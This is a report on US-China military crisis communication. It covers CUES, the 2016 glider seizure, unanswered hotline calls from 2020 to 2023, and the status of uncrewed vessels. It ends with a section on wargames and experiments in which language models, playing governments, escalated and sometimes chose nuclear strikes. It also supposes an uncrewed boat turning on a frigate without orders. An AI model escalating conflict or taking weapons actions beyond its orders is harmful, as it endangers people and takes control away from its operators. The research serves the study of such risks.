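An uncrewed boat can meet the first two conditions. It might meet the third if command by an officer ashore or on another ship counts. It does not meet the fourth unless others accept that the operators at their consoles are its crew.

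CUES defines a naval auxiliary as a vessel, other than a warship, that a state's armed forces own or exclusively control and that is currently on non-commercial government service. The definition doesn't require a crew, so a navy's uncrewed patrol boat seems to qualify, provided that it is a "vessel". Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* reports that legal scholars still debate whether uncrewed craft are vessels, and that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines neither "vessel" nor "ship".

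The U.S. Department of the Navy (2008) classed four uncrewed surface craft as "vessels of the Navy" under COLREGS. In the same notice, it said they could not fully comply with some of the regulations because of their special construction and purpose. A critic could argue that the Navy cannot claim vessel status for these craft while excusing them from some of a vessel's duties. A 2024 article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that remotely piloted boats do not conform to COLREGS and that foreign adversaries exploit this to seize them. It reports that China and Iran argue that such craft break maritime law and endanger sailors.

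Whether the Rules of Behavior memorandum covers uncrewed systems depends on whether the list of terms in its first annex repeats the crew condition. The preamble cites two bodies of rules that support opposite readings. The traditional definition of a military aircraft also requires a crew aboard; the copy of the San Remo Manual in the Legal Tools Database defines it as "commanded by a member of the armed forces and manned by a crew". Under that definition, the memorandum would exclude every drone. It would cover aerial drones if read in line with CUES, and also uncrewed boats if they count as auxiliaries. In its 2024 report, CNAS recommends amending the US–China agreements to cover uncrewed systems, which would make little sense if the texts already covered them clearly.

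Even with a clear definition, many of the duties would be hard to apply to uncrewed craft because they assume a person who can see, speak and judge. Answering a call to an "unknown station" in English requires someone listening to channel 16. Pilots can read each other's hand signals, but a drone has nobody in the cockpit to make them. A remote operator can perform some of these duties over a data link, as long as the link holds. Under the code, aircraft should follow its communication procedures "to the extent that they are able", so a drone with no voice radio can comply without answering any calls.

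### The drone seizure of 2016

About two years after the two ministries signed the memorandum, a dispute arose over the status of an uncrewed craft. On 15 December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders were small, slow and unarmed, and collected data on the sea. A Chinese navy rescue ship that had been following the Bowditch came within about 500 yards, lowered a small boat and took one of the gliders.

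The Americans radioed the Chinese ship and asked for the glider back. Freeman and McFarland report that the ship acknowledged the messages and then ignored them. It sailed away with the glider aboard. They add that nobody seems to have used the DTL.

The next day the Pentagon made the seizure public, described the glider as a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded its return. China's defence ministry replied on 17 December that the crew had found an unidentified device in the water and had picked it up to make sure it did not endanger passing ships. The ministry said it would return the glider in an "appropriate" way, complained that Washington had hyped the affair, and repeated its objection to American surveys and reconnaissance near China. Donald Trump, then president-elect, accused China of stealing the glider and later suggested that China should keep it. On 20 December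 the Chinese navy handed the glider to an American destroyer near the site of the seizure.

The two governments disagreed about whether the glider was a vessel or an unidentified device. Under CUES, naval ships have sovereign immunity, and any interference with one infringes the sovereignty of its flag state. If the glider was a vessel, taking it was roughly equivalent to boarding a small American ship, but if it was an unidentified device, the Chinese crew had cleared a hazard from a shipping lane. The Chinese explanation became hard to believe once the Bowditch had radioed to claim the glider, but Beijing could give it without denying anything the Americans could prove.

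The Chinese crew handled the radio more or less correctly, which is awkward for anyone who relies on CUES. Under the code, a ship should answer when called, and this one did. CUES does not require it to explain itself or do what the caller wants, and expressly leaves the exchange of information to the captain. Working radio contact therefore did not stop the seizure, and diplomats needed five days to reverse it.

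The case was also mild. The glider had not moved in an alarming way, its owner was nearby, and neither side had reason to fear an attack. The Bowditch's crew could say exactly what the glider was and what it had been doing. None of this would be true if a craft's own operators had lost track of it.

### A drone that turns without an order

The uncrewed American boat in the earlier example, which loses its link at night and later turns towards a Chinese frigate, is such a craft. Suppose it counts as a naval auxiliary, so CUES applies in full, and it carries a missile launcher fixed to point forwards. Its engine, rudder and sensors all work, but its software has set a new course based on a mistaken assessment.

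| Rule in the code | What a crewed ship would do | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collision early and clearly | Turn away in good time | Holds its course; it may swerve late if its collision software recognises the frigate |
| Safe speed | Slow down enough to be able to stop | Keeps to whatever speed its designers set |
| Safe separation | Judge the distance from conditions and the other ship's intentions | Applies a programmed distance, if it has one, since the code gives no figure |
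| Keep clear of formations | Avoid crossing ahead of ships sailing together | Complies only if it can recognise a formation |
| Breakdown signals | Sound six blasts and show two red lights | Shows nothing, because it detects no breakdown |
| Do not aim weapons | Keep launchers and fire-control radar turned away | Points its launcher at the frigate simply by turning |
| Answer the radio | Reply in English and give a call sign | Stays silent, unless its designers gave it an automatic reply |
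| Exchange intentions (optional) | Explain the turn | Can at most broadcast its position, course and speed |
| Report interference with command systems | Identify the source and ask it to stop | Cannot tell anyone; its operators may not know whether someone jammed the link |

Designers could fix several of these lines. Collision avoidance, speed and lights depend on sensors and code, and a boat could play a recorded message on channel 16 whenever someone calls it. The breakdown signal is harder to fix. Designers could have a boat show two red lights when it loses contact with its operators, but the boat cannot detect that a turn is a mistake, because the same software that would have to flag the error has just calculated that the turn is correct.

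The lights might also mislead. Under COLREGS, two red lights mark a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. A frigate captain who sees them on a boat steering steadily towards him may conclude that the signal is false. The existing rules have no separate signal to show that an uncrewed craft's operators have lost control, and CNAS proposes one.

The row on weapons matters most to the frigate's crew. A human commander who turned his launcher towards a foreign warship would know how it looked and might turn away or explain at once. CUES defines this duty by what a prudent commander would avoid, but here the nearest commander is in a control room, perhaps far away. He is still responsible under CUES, which states that nothing in it frees a commander from the consequences of neglecting precautions against collision. But that responsibility is settled after the event, and he cannot take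 those precautions while the link is down.

The frigate's captain also has duties, and carrying them out gives him some help in judging whether the boat is a threat. He can call it as an unknown station, but he learns little when it doesn't reply, because a hostile boat and a broken one would both stay silent. He must also avoid a collision whatever the boat does. If he turns away early and the boat stays on its original course, that would suggest it was not pursuing him. If it follows him, he has much stronger reason to think that something is steering it at his ship. In open water the turn takes a few minutes. He will be less willing to make it if he is guarding another ship, or if his orders treat giving way in those waters as conceding a claim.

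The code would more clearly cover an aerial drone that strayed in the same way, but it would require even less of the drone. The drone could stay silent if it were unable to communicate, because the code requires communication only as far as the drone is able. The advice against mock attacks near ships would still apply, and a drone that dived towards the frigate by mistake would breach it even though nobody had staged an attack.

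### Notice of major activities

Each side can reduce such surprises by telling the other beforehand what it will see. The Notification memorandum sounds as if it provides for this.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) is much narrower than its title suggests. It has no general definition of a major activity and no threshold, such as a number of ships or troops. The annexes, of which there were two in 2014, determine what the two sides notify each other about.

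Annex I covers policy. The two ministries intend to brief each other on defence white papers, strategies, speeches and other official announcements, before or at the same time as publication where appropriate. Either ministry may ask for more information or a meeting with the people who wrote the document.

Annex II covers the observation of exercises. Either side may invite the other in writing, at least eight weeks ahead, to send observers, and the other side accepts or declines in writing. The host chooses the programme and decides what the observers see. If a third country is co-hosting, it must also agree.

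Neither annex requires a ministry to announce a fleet movement, a missile launch, or an exercise to which it has invited nobody. The United States wanted to go further and reach an agreement on notice of ballistic missile launches, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *US, China Agree on Military Protocols* (2014). The 2015 annexes dealt with air encounters and crisis calls instead.

The two sides made the whole arrangement voluntary. Its terms use the verbs "should", "may" and "intend", and either ministry can withdraw by written notice. Neither may pass on what it learns to third parties without written consent. Colonels or civilians of similar rank meet once a year to review the past year's notifications and write a joint assessment. They meet just before the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of more senior defence officials. A side that sent no notifications would face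 an awkward discussion but no penalty.

These arrangements could be applied to autonomous weapons in modest ways without amendment. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, is the kind of policy document that Annex I covers, and Chinese officers could ask to meet the people who wrote it. Under Annex II, the US Navy could invite them to an exercise and show them what its uncrewed boats do when they lose contact with their operators. A frigate captain whose navy had seen this could more easily recognise a boat that behaved differently, though he would still have no warning of any particular turn.

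### The crisis annex and the video link

The 2015 annex on crisis calls extended the DTL to video but did not shorten the time in which the other side may reply. Its clause on reviewing calls afterwards may be more useful. According to the text published by the USC US-China Institute, the annual meeting should review how many DTL calls took place and discuss the circumstances of all proposed calls, including any that were refused. An American colonel can therefore ask his counterpart some months later why nobody accepted a call, and the two can try to agree on what would have made it acceptable. This process is slow and depends on the annual meeting, which China can also prevent.

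The annex defines a crisis by reference to the scope of the 2008 Defense Telephone Link (DTL) agreement, and it neither mentions nor excludes incidents caused by a machine. Its stated goals include communicating "the nature of the military crisis", so an official could use it to report a software fault.

### A hotline for cybercrime

An automated cyber action might not fit clearly under either these military arrangements or a civilian one. In September 2015, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property. They also announced a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which was to meet by the end of that year and twice a year afterwards (Glaser and Vitello 2016, *US-China Relations*). The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security led the American side, and ministers responsible for police and security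 led the Chinese side.

A hotline followed in 2016 for raising disputes that came up when one country asked the other for help with a cybercrime case, for example if investigators had requested information about a server and received no answer. It connected law enforcement officials and dealt with crimes that had already occurred. If an American program were found inside a Chinese military network, these officials would not know what the armed forces were running and would probably lack permission to discuss it.

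### Talks between the staffs

By 2017 the two countries had lines between presidents, ministers and police officials, but no regular talks between the staffs that plan operations. In August of that year General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Fang Fenghui, head of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department, signed a framework in Beijing for a Joint Staff Dialogue Mechanism. Direct contact between the two staffs was meant to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Officers one level below the chiefs led the first meeting, in Washington that November.

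This was the right level for a question about an uncrewed boat, because joint staff officers are close enough to operations to find out what a unit is doing and senior enough to get an answer quickly. But the dialogue was a meeting, with no duty officer on call, and it was easy to interrupt. Fang lost his post within about two weeks of signing, and a military court later imprisoned him for corruption. In September 2018, Beijing postponed a round due that month after Washington imposed sanctions on a Chinese military procurement body for buying Russian weapons.

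The two defence establishments created a Crisis Communications Working Group in 2020, when relations were much worse. Freeman and McFarland list that year's disputes over COVID-19, the expulsion of American journalists from China and the closure of the Chinese consulate in Houston. Defence officials and officers held the group's first meeting by video on 28 and 29 October to discuss how to prevent crises, communicate during them and review them afterwards.

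The group discusses how the existing channels should work, but it does not operate a communication line or issue rules for ships or aircraft. Its agenda could include what a duty officer should say when a machine has acted and nobody yet knows why. The group has met rarely. Global Times counts a session in November 2026 as the fourth, which would mean about one session every two years if the numbering starts in 2020.

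## 2020 to 2025: calls answered, calls refused and contacts restored

When the crisis communications group first met in late October 2020, some people in Beijing feared that the United States was about to attack. American media had reported a plan to strike Chinese-held islands in the South China Sea with MQ-9 drones. Chinese state media speculated that President Trump wanted an "October surprise", a military crisis that would help him win the election on 3 November. During the scare, the two countries' top generals spoke over the DTL. In the next two crises, over Taiwan in 2022 and a balloon in 2023, Chinese officials did not take the Pentagon's calls.

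### The calls of October 2020 and January 2021

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the first call. His memorandum to Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, gives the most detailed chronology. On 22 October 2020 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, told him to contact General Li Zuocheng, who led the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department. Milley's staff requested the call on 26 October, and the two generals spoke on 30 October.

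The memorandum also describes how the DTL worked in practice. Milley's staff sent each request through the defence attaché's office at the American embassy in Beijing, which passed it to the Chinese military's Office for International Military Cooperation. Milley wrote that he had no other means of reaching the Chinese military and that arranging a call took "days if not weeks". Under the 2015 annex on crisis calls, a call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the proposal. This call took about twice as long to arrange, although both sides wanted it.

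Only the two generals appeared on screen, while staff on both sides listened. American intelligence had indicated that the Chinese expected an attack, and Milley told Li that none was coming. In testimony to the Senate, he summarised his message as "Stay calm, steady, and deescalate" (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*, 2021). Freeman and McFarland partly credit Track 2 dialogues (talks between non-officials, often former officers and scholars), through which Chinese worries had reached the Pentagon.

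Milley's call repeated at a higher level what other Americans had been saying for days, so Li had probably heard the message already. On 20 October, a Pentagon official responsible for China had spoken to his Chinese counterpart. On 29 October, the day before Milley's call, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, told reporters that Esper had denied the reports through military and diplomatic channels. Wu called it "very important" for the two militaries to keep communicating, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military talks for crisis communication; ‘October Surprise’ a rumor* (2020).

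It is hard to tell how much the call calmed the Chinese military. In Milley's chronology, reports of lower Chinese readiness first appear on 30 January 2021, three months after the call and ten days after Trump left office. Freeman and McFarland count the call as a success, and Li heard a clear denial from an officer in a position to know. But the change of president may have done more to end the scare.

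Milley wanted another call with China in November, and his staff proposed the 18th, but no call took place, and his memorandum gives no reason. On 14 December the Chinese military stayed away from a video meeting under the 1998 maritime agreement. According to South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*, the Americans accused China of "not honouring its agreement", while the Chinese side complained that the Americans had tried to force a meeting before the two sides had settled the agenda. The agreement does require both sides to approve the agenda, which supports the Chinese complaint. On 31 December China requested a call with Milley and offered 8 or 15 January.

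Generals Milley and Li spoke on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. The Chinese had asked for the call on 31 December, before the riot, although Task & Purpose (2021), an American military news site, reported that Milley called to assure Li that American democracy was stable. He may well have told Li so.

Both calls caused trouble for Milley at home after the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described them in *Peril* in September 2021. Critics accused him of betraying his country by promising to warn Li of an attack. Milley told a House committee that he would never "tip off any enemy" about a real plan, and that civilian officials had known about his conversations with Li. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) defended the calls as reassurance meant to keep relations stable. Writers on Chinese crisis behaviour often point out that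 a Chinese officer who talks to Americans risks accusations of disloyalty, which Milley also faced, though with much milder consequences.

### August 2022: the Pelosi visit

In the summer of 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, planned a trip to Taiwan. Beijing believes such visits treat the island as a separate country. The channels were working at the time. Li and Milley held a video call on 7 July (Jiang, 2022, *Chinese general tells US military to eschew provocation*, China Daily), and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping spoke on 28 July.

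Biden and Xi spoke privately and directly five days before Pelosi landed in Taiwan, but the call may have made matters worse. *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by an American and a Chinese institute, each of which interviewed more than a dozen policymakers and analysts in its own country. The interviewees disagreed about what the leaders had settled. Some of the Chinese thought the two must already have agreed that Pelosi would stay away, because otherwise they would not have spoken. Others saw the call as an attempt to manage a visit that both governments knew was coming. Some Americans believed Biden had made it clear to Xi that he would do nothing to stop her.

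Pelosi arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. From 4 August, China held large exercises around the island and fired ballistic missiles over it. Senior Pentagon officials called their Chinese counterparts several times that week and got no answer. Freeman and McFarland name Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, among those who failed to get through. Less than two years earlier, at the first meeting of the crisis communications group, the two sides had agreed on the importance of "timely communication during a crisis", in the words of a Pentagon statement quoted by the South China Morning Post.

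### What China cancelled

On 5 August China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) listed eight measures against the United States. Three concerned the armed forces:

- China cancelled a talk between theatre commanders, the officers who run each side's operations in a region.
- It cancelled the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which it had never called off before.
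- It cancelled meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement.

The other five items suspended cooperation on illegal migration, legal assistance in criminal cases, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change. The DTL is not on the list. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022) translates the first item in the Chinese text as a "phone call" between theatre commanders. China thus called off a conversation and two sets of meetings, but did not withdraw from the maritime agreement itself.

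China's cancellation of military talks in 2022 did not end all contact between the two militaries, although many accounts claim it did. Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022) reported that China was "severing its lines of communication" on defence, and The Washington Times (2023) wrote that Beijing had suspended "all contact". But on the day of the announcement, the White House spokesman John Kirby said that senior officers could still talk if necessary, "and even at the tactical level". Three days later, *Halt of Sino-US military talks shows country's resolve to safeguard core interest* (Jiang, 2022) listed the defence telephone line separately from the cancelled talks, among the other mechanisms that the two militaries had set up. In *Scrapping U.S.-China military talks deepens risk at dangerous time* (Torode, 2022), an American official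 said that Washington took the unanswered calls as a sign of displeasure and did not think China had cut the line. Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, met in person in November 2022.

Chinese officials stopped answering the DTL, but China did not suspend it. The distinction made no difference to an American trying to get through that week. It mattered afterwards because Chinese officials could start answering again whenever they liked, whereas restoring the cancelled talks took a presidential summit.

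The yearly review of refused DTL calls is tied to the policy talks, so the cancellation also left the Americans without a regular meeting at which to ask why nobody had answered.

Chinese officials defended the measures. Wu Qian called them "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate", China Daily reported. But a researcher in the Chinese military, who spoke to Jiang anonymously, thought that less communication would make conflict between the two countries more likely and bring it on faster, and he feared that the talks might never resume. Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, told Torode that she expected the talks to resume eventually, but that China first had to "signal toughness and resolve". They did resume, though the policy talks took 17 months to restart.

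### February 2023: the balloon

In early February 2023 a Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted across the United States. An American F-22 shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei, but China declined. The Pentagon disclosed the refusal on 7 February (CNN, 2023).

Beijing had expressed "regret" over the balloon, which it described as a weather balloon blown off course. On the Thursday its defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, explained the refusal. He called the use of force against a civilian craft an "irresponsible and erroneous move", according to The Washington Times (2023). When the Pentagon disclosed the refusal, it had said that the two sides needed open lines to manage the relationship responsibly. According to Freeman and McFarland, American officials had understood that the two sides set up the DTL for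 this kind of event. But the procedure allows either side to refuse.

The request came after the Americans had fired, so a call could not have affected the decision to shoot. Wei could still have used it to tell Austin what the balloon was and how it had got there.

| | October 2020 | January 2021 | August 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | United States | China | United States | United States |
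| Line | DTL, by video | DTL, by video | Pentagon calls to senior counterparts | Secure call between ministers |
| Result | Call after 4 days | Call after 8 days, on a date China proposed | No answer | Refusal |
| Main American statement afterwards | The call conveyed reassurance | The call conveyed reassurance | China was overreacting | Open lines are necessary |
| Main Chinese statement afterwards | Communication is very important (said the day before the call) | None known | The countermeasures were moderate | The United States had spoiled the atmosphere |

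### Why Chinese officials refuse

Freeman and McFarland collect several explanations and use the phrase "seatbelts for speeders" for the most common one. A driver who feels safe may go faster, and Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines and safety rules make the United States bolder in its operations near China. Chinese speakers put this objection in terms of causes. On their view, the danger is the quarrel over Taiwan, and a telephone line distracts from it. Meng Xiangqing, of the Chinese military's National Defense University, told state television in August 2022 that the two sides had talked about regional security for years, but that the United States had broken its commitments on Taiwan anyway and "even made things worse".

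This explanation fits late 2020 well. Li's call with Milley did not set rules or approve American patrols, but the maritime meeting that the Chinese military skipped six weeks later was supposed to review unsafe encounters and rules of behaviour. The explanation fits the balloon incident badly, because the balloon was Chinese and was flying over American territory, so talking about it would not have legitimised any American operation near China.

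According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese military writers also treat a crisis as an opportunity for a state to show resolve and improve its bargaining position, while keeping the escalation under "effective control". A quick reassuring call would relieve the pressure too early. Chinese interviewees told Scobell and colleagues that the August 2022 exercises demonstrated "situation control", and credited them with keeping the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, from visiting Taiwan. In 2020 China had no such pressure to exploit. It thought the Americans were about to act, and the uncertainty was hurting China.

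The Chinese interviewees generally thought that China's signals before the visit had been consistent and clear, and that the American ones had been muddled. Several were frustrated that Washington had paid so little attention to anything short of military exercises. They wanted the Americans to know exactly how angry Beijing was, and would not accept the stronger claim, made by some writers, that Beijing values ambiguity for its own sake. When Chinese officials left the telephone unanswered, the Americans were unsure only about what would happen next.

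A less flattering explanation is that the Chinese system is hierarchical. Information flows mostly downwards, and a junior official who talks directly to a foreign government may face charges of foreign influence, so everyone waits for the top leadership to decide on a response. The 2020 call is consistent with this, because four days passed between the request and the conversation, and the defence ministry had announced its position before Li appeared on screen. Hierarchy explains delay well and may also explain the silence of August 2022, but in February 2023 someone in Beijing did decide to refuse.

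Chinese scholars emphasize the balance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were military equals, whereas the United States and China are not, and that the weaker side cannot risk being as open in building crisis mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate ahead of "reassurance and risk reduction" and is highly secretive. But China was also the weaker side in 2020, when Li took a call, so weakness alone cannot explain why Wei refused one. What a call would reveal may matter more. Li gave away little by listening to a reassurance, while Wei would have faced questions about what the Americans believed was a spy balloon.

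American officials reject most of this reasoning. The Pentagon's spokesman said in August 2022 that "any responsible state" would see that such contacts matter most when relations are worst. According to George Washington University students, Mara Karlin, then a senior Pentagon official, made the point that deep hostility need not prevent practical restraint. She noted that the United States had tried to limit the risk of escalation with Moscow even after Russia invaded Ukraine, and had postponed a routine missile test in March 2022 for that reason.

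The two governments disagreed about how far military communication had broken down. A senior American defence official said in 2023 that China had refused or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks with the Pentagon since 2021, as well as nearly ten at working level, according to Inquirer's *The China-US military chill*. In August of that year Wu Qian said that military communication "has not stopped", as reported in South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*. Both statements can be true, since attachés and staff officers can keep exchanging messages while their ministers are not speaking.

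What Beijing wanted to learn from a call predicts its response better than any one of these explanations. Chinese leaders took calls in October 2020 and January 2021, when they were afraid and an American general could tell them whether their fear was justified, but refused them in 2022 and 2023, when they were angry and the Americans wanted to talk. Freeman and McFarland make a similar comparison and conclude that the two countries may have different ideas of what a real crisis is. But the evidence is only one scare and two refusals, and nobody has explained why the call Milley wanted in November 2020 never happened.

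### Contacts restored, 2023 to 2025

Li Shangfu's appointment to succeed Wei as defence minister made a thaw harder. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018, when he led the procurement body that Washington punished for buying Russian weapons. The Pentagon maintained that the sanctions did not prevent him from meeting Austin. Li and other Chinese officials first wanted signs of "mutual respect", including fewer American patrols off China's coast and an end to arms sales to Taiwan. China dismissed Li in October 2023, which removed one obstacle without either side conceding.

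Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The contacts came back over the next ten months:

- On 21 December 2023 General Charles Brown, Milley's successor, held a video call with General Liu Zhenli, Li Zuocheng's successor. The two countries' top officers had not spoken since the summer of 2022.
- On 8 and 9 January 2024 officials held the Defense Policy Coordination Talks at the Pentagon, according to U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). The previous round had been in September 2021.
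- In April 2024 the two sides held working-level talks on safe encounters between their naval and air forces. Austin also spoke by video with the new defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, for the first time, as Air University reported.
- On 31 May 2024 Austin and Dong met in Singapore. The U.S. Department of Defense said afterwards that theatre commanders would resume calls "in the coming months" and that the crisis communications group would meet by the end of the year.
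- In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, held a video call with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command.

All three sets of talks that China had cancelled in August 2022 were running again. The commanders' call was the most useful addition for handling an incident at sea, because these officers control the ships. Wu Yanan's command covers the South China Sea, where an uncrewed American boat might meet a Chinese frigate. The Eastern Theatre Command controls the forces around Taiwan, so Wu would not have been the right person to call in August 2022.

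The second Trump administration continued the effort. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dong in Malaysia in autumn 2025, on the sidelines of a meeting of Asian defence ministers. They agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate", in Hegseth's words, and later repeated the commitment by telephone, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect. They observe that China usually negotiates about crisis communication after a crisis, to repair relations, and then does not use the resulting arrangements in the next crisis.

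They have good grounds for doubt, since Li and Milley held a routine call in July 2022, less than a month before the Chinese side stopped answering. Still, regular contact has some value even if it lapses in a crisis. Milley and Li had agreed in 2019 to hold quarterly calls and had spoken twice before the 2020 scare, so Li already knew Milley when Milley told him that no attack was coming.

### When the sender does not yet know

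Milley could answer Li's question at once because, as he later told the Senate, he was "certain" that Trump did not intend to attack. But if an uncrewed US Navy boat turned towards a Chinese frigate without an order, officials could deny having ordered the turn but could not yet explain it or promise that it would not happen again. Engineers might find the fault within four days, the time it took to arrange the 2020 call, but the encounter would be over by then, and the call could at best prevent retaliation or a second incident.

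If the machine were Chinese, the delays would probably add up, because officers would wait for the leadership to decide what to say, and the leadership would wait for engineers to find out what had happened. Something similar occurred in August 2022, when Chinese missiles landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone and China's foreign ministry addressed the matter only when a foreign reporter asked about it. All the Chinese interviewees told Scobell and colleagues that China had not meant the landings as a signal, and one American guessed that the targeting officers had used an inaccurate map. The balloon is closer still to the case of an uncrewed boat, because China said the balloon had strayed off course, and China refused to talk.

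An American machine might be slightly more likely to lead to a conversation, since Chinese officials have accepted calls when they feared an attack. But an armed boat heading for a frigate would both frighten and anger them. They were mainly afraid in 2020 and mainly angry in 2022, so neither case shows whether they would accept a call when they felt both.

Actions that the other side can observe, such as a navy stopping every boat of the same type, should help, but only if the other side understands them. On 4 August 2022 the United States announced that it was postponing an intercontinental ballistic missile test to show that it did not want to escalate. Chinese interviewees told Scobell and colleagues that they had not recognised this as a signal until American participants pointed it out at a Track 2 meeting. A Chinese admiral who saw American boats stop might think that they were regrouping,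 and the Americans would need him to answer their call so that they could explain why the boats had stopped.

Even then, an honest caller might not be believed. On 20 July 2022, two weeks before Pelosi's visit, reporters asked Biden about her plans. He replied that the military thought the trip was a bad idea, but added, "I don't know what the status of it is." Some American interviewees found it unlikely that he did not know, while Chinese interviewees took the remark as a sign that the White House and the Pentagon disagreed. A defence secretary who said he did not know why his own boat had turned on a Chinese warship would be making a much stranger claim than Biden's, which concerned another politician's travel plans.

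## What wargames, model experiments and real incidents show about AI and escalation

Nobody has documented a military crisis that began with an AI system acting on its own. The evidence on how one might unfold comes from wargames, from experiments in which language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) advise or play governments, and from a civilian incident in July 2026. In one experiment, players used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Others found almost no nuclear use, including one with a model that had used nuclear weapons freely in a different experiment. The results therefore depend a good deal on how researchers set up each test.

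### The early games, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, presumably because a threat is harder to withdraw once a machine controls it. At sea, the other side would often miss that signal because a system's level of autonomy is hard to see from outside.

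RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. It called the work exploratory. A single game can show that fast machines may cause escalation, but not how often they would.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used language models instead of human players. In each game, one model ran eight imaginary nations that dealt with one another over 14 simulated days. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Every day each nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and could send messages. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

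All five models escalated in some form, sometimes suddenly, and most did so even from a peaceful start. The simulated nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one launched a nuclear weapon. Rivera and colleagues warn that the wording of the instructions they gave the models probably affected the results, and that their findings are not strong evidence of how such agents would behave in general.

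*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame about what a government should do after its own AI weapon has hurt someone, a question neither earlier study covered. In the game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China set in 2026. An American carrier group was facing many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

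The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used it regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The organisers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended and asked for a plan. Some teams faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others faced one that wanted to maintain the status quo.

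The weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's training had no measurable effect on what the experts recommended before the misfire, but China's posture affected what they recommended afterwards. The game covers only one side of the problem, because the players knew the misfire was an accident and nobody played the Chinese officers who had just come under fire and had to decide whether to believe that.

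Lamparth and colleagues then had three GPT models play the game as simulated teams, with members' backgrounds drawn from those of the first 107 experts. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed on many individual actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon pick targets automatically.

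The simulated discussions also had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A staff officer using one of these models to rehearse how rival leaders might take an apology would have got much the same answer whoever the leaders were.

### Changing the prompt

The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, found results similar to those of Rivera and colleagues.

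Making a model escalate less turned out to be fairly easy, though. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Each action carried a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. The researchers changed either the instructions or the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, and ran each version ten times.

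| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Less than one point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to plan for unintended responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any change, each nation averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across eight nations and ten games. With the de-escalation instruction, they took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

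Fewer than 50 extra words in the prompt halved the model's escalation, but some escalation still occurred in every version of the game. The scoring did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so it is unclear whether restraint made them less successful. If such a small change can reduce escalation, an officer who writes a careless prompt, or asks only how to win, may increase it. The two researchers tested one model and say that others would need the same trial.

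### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

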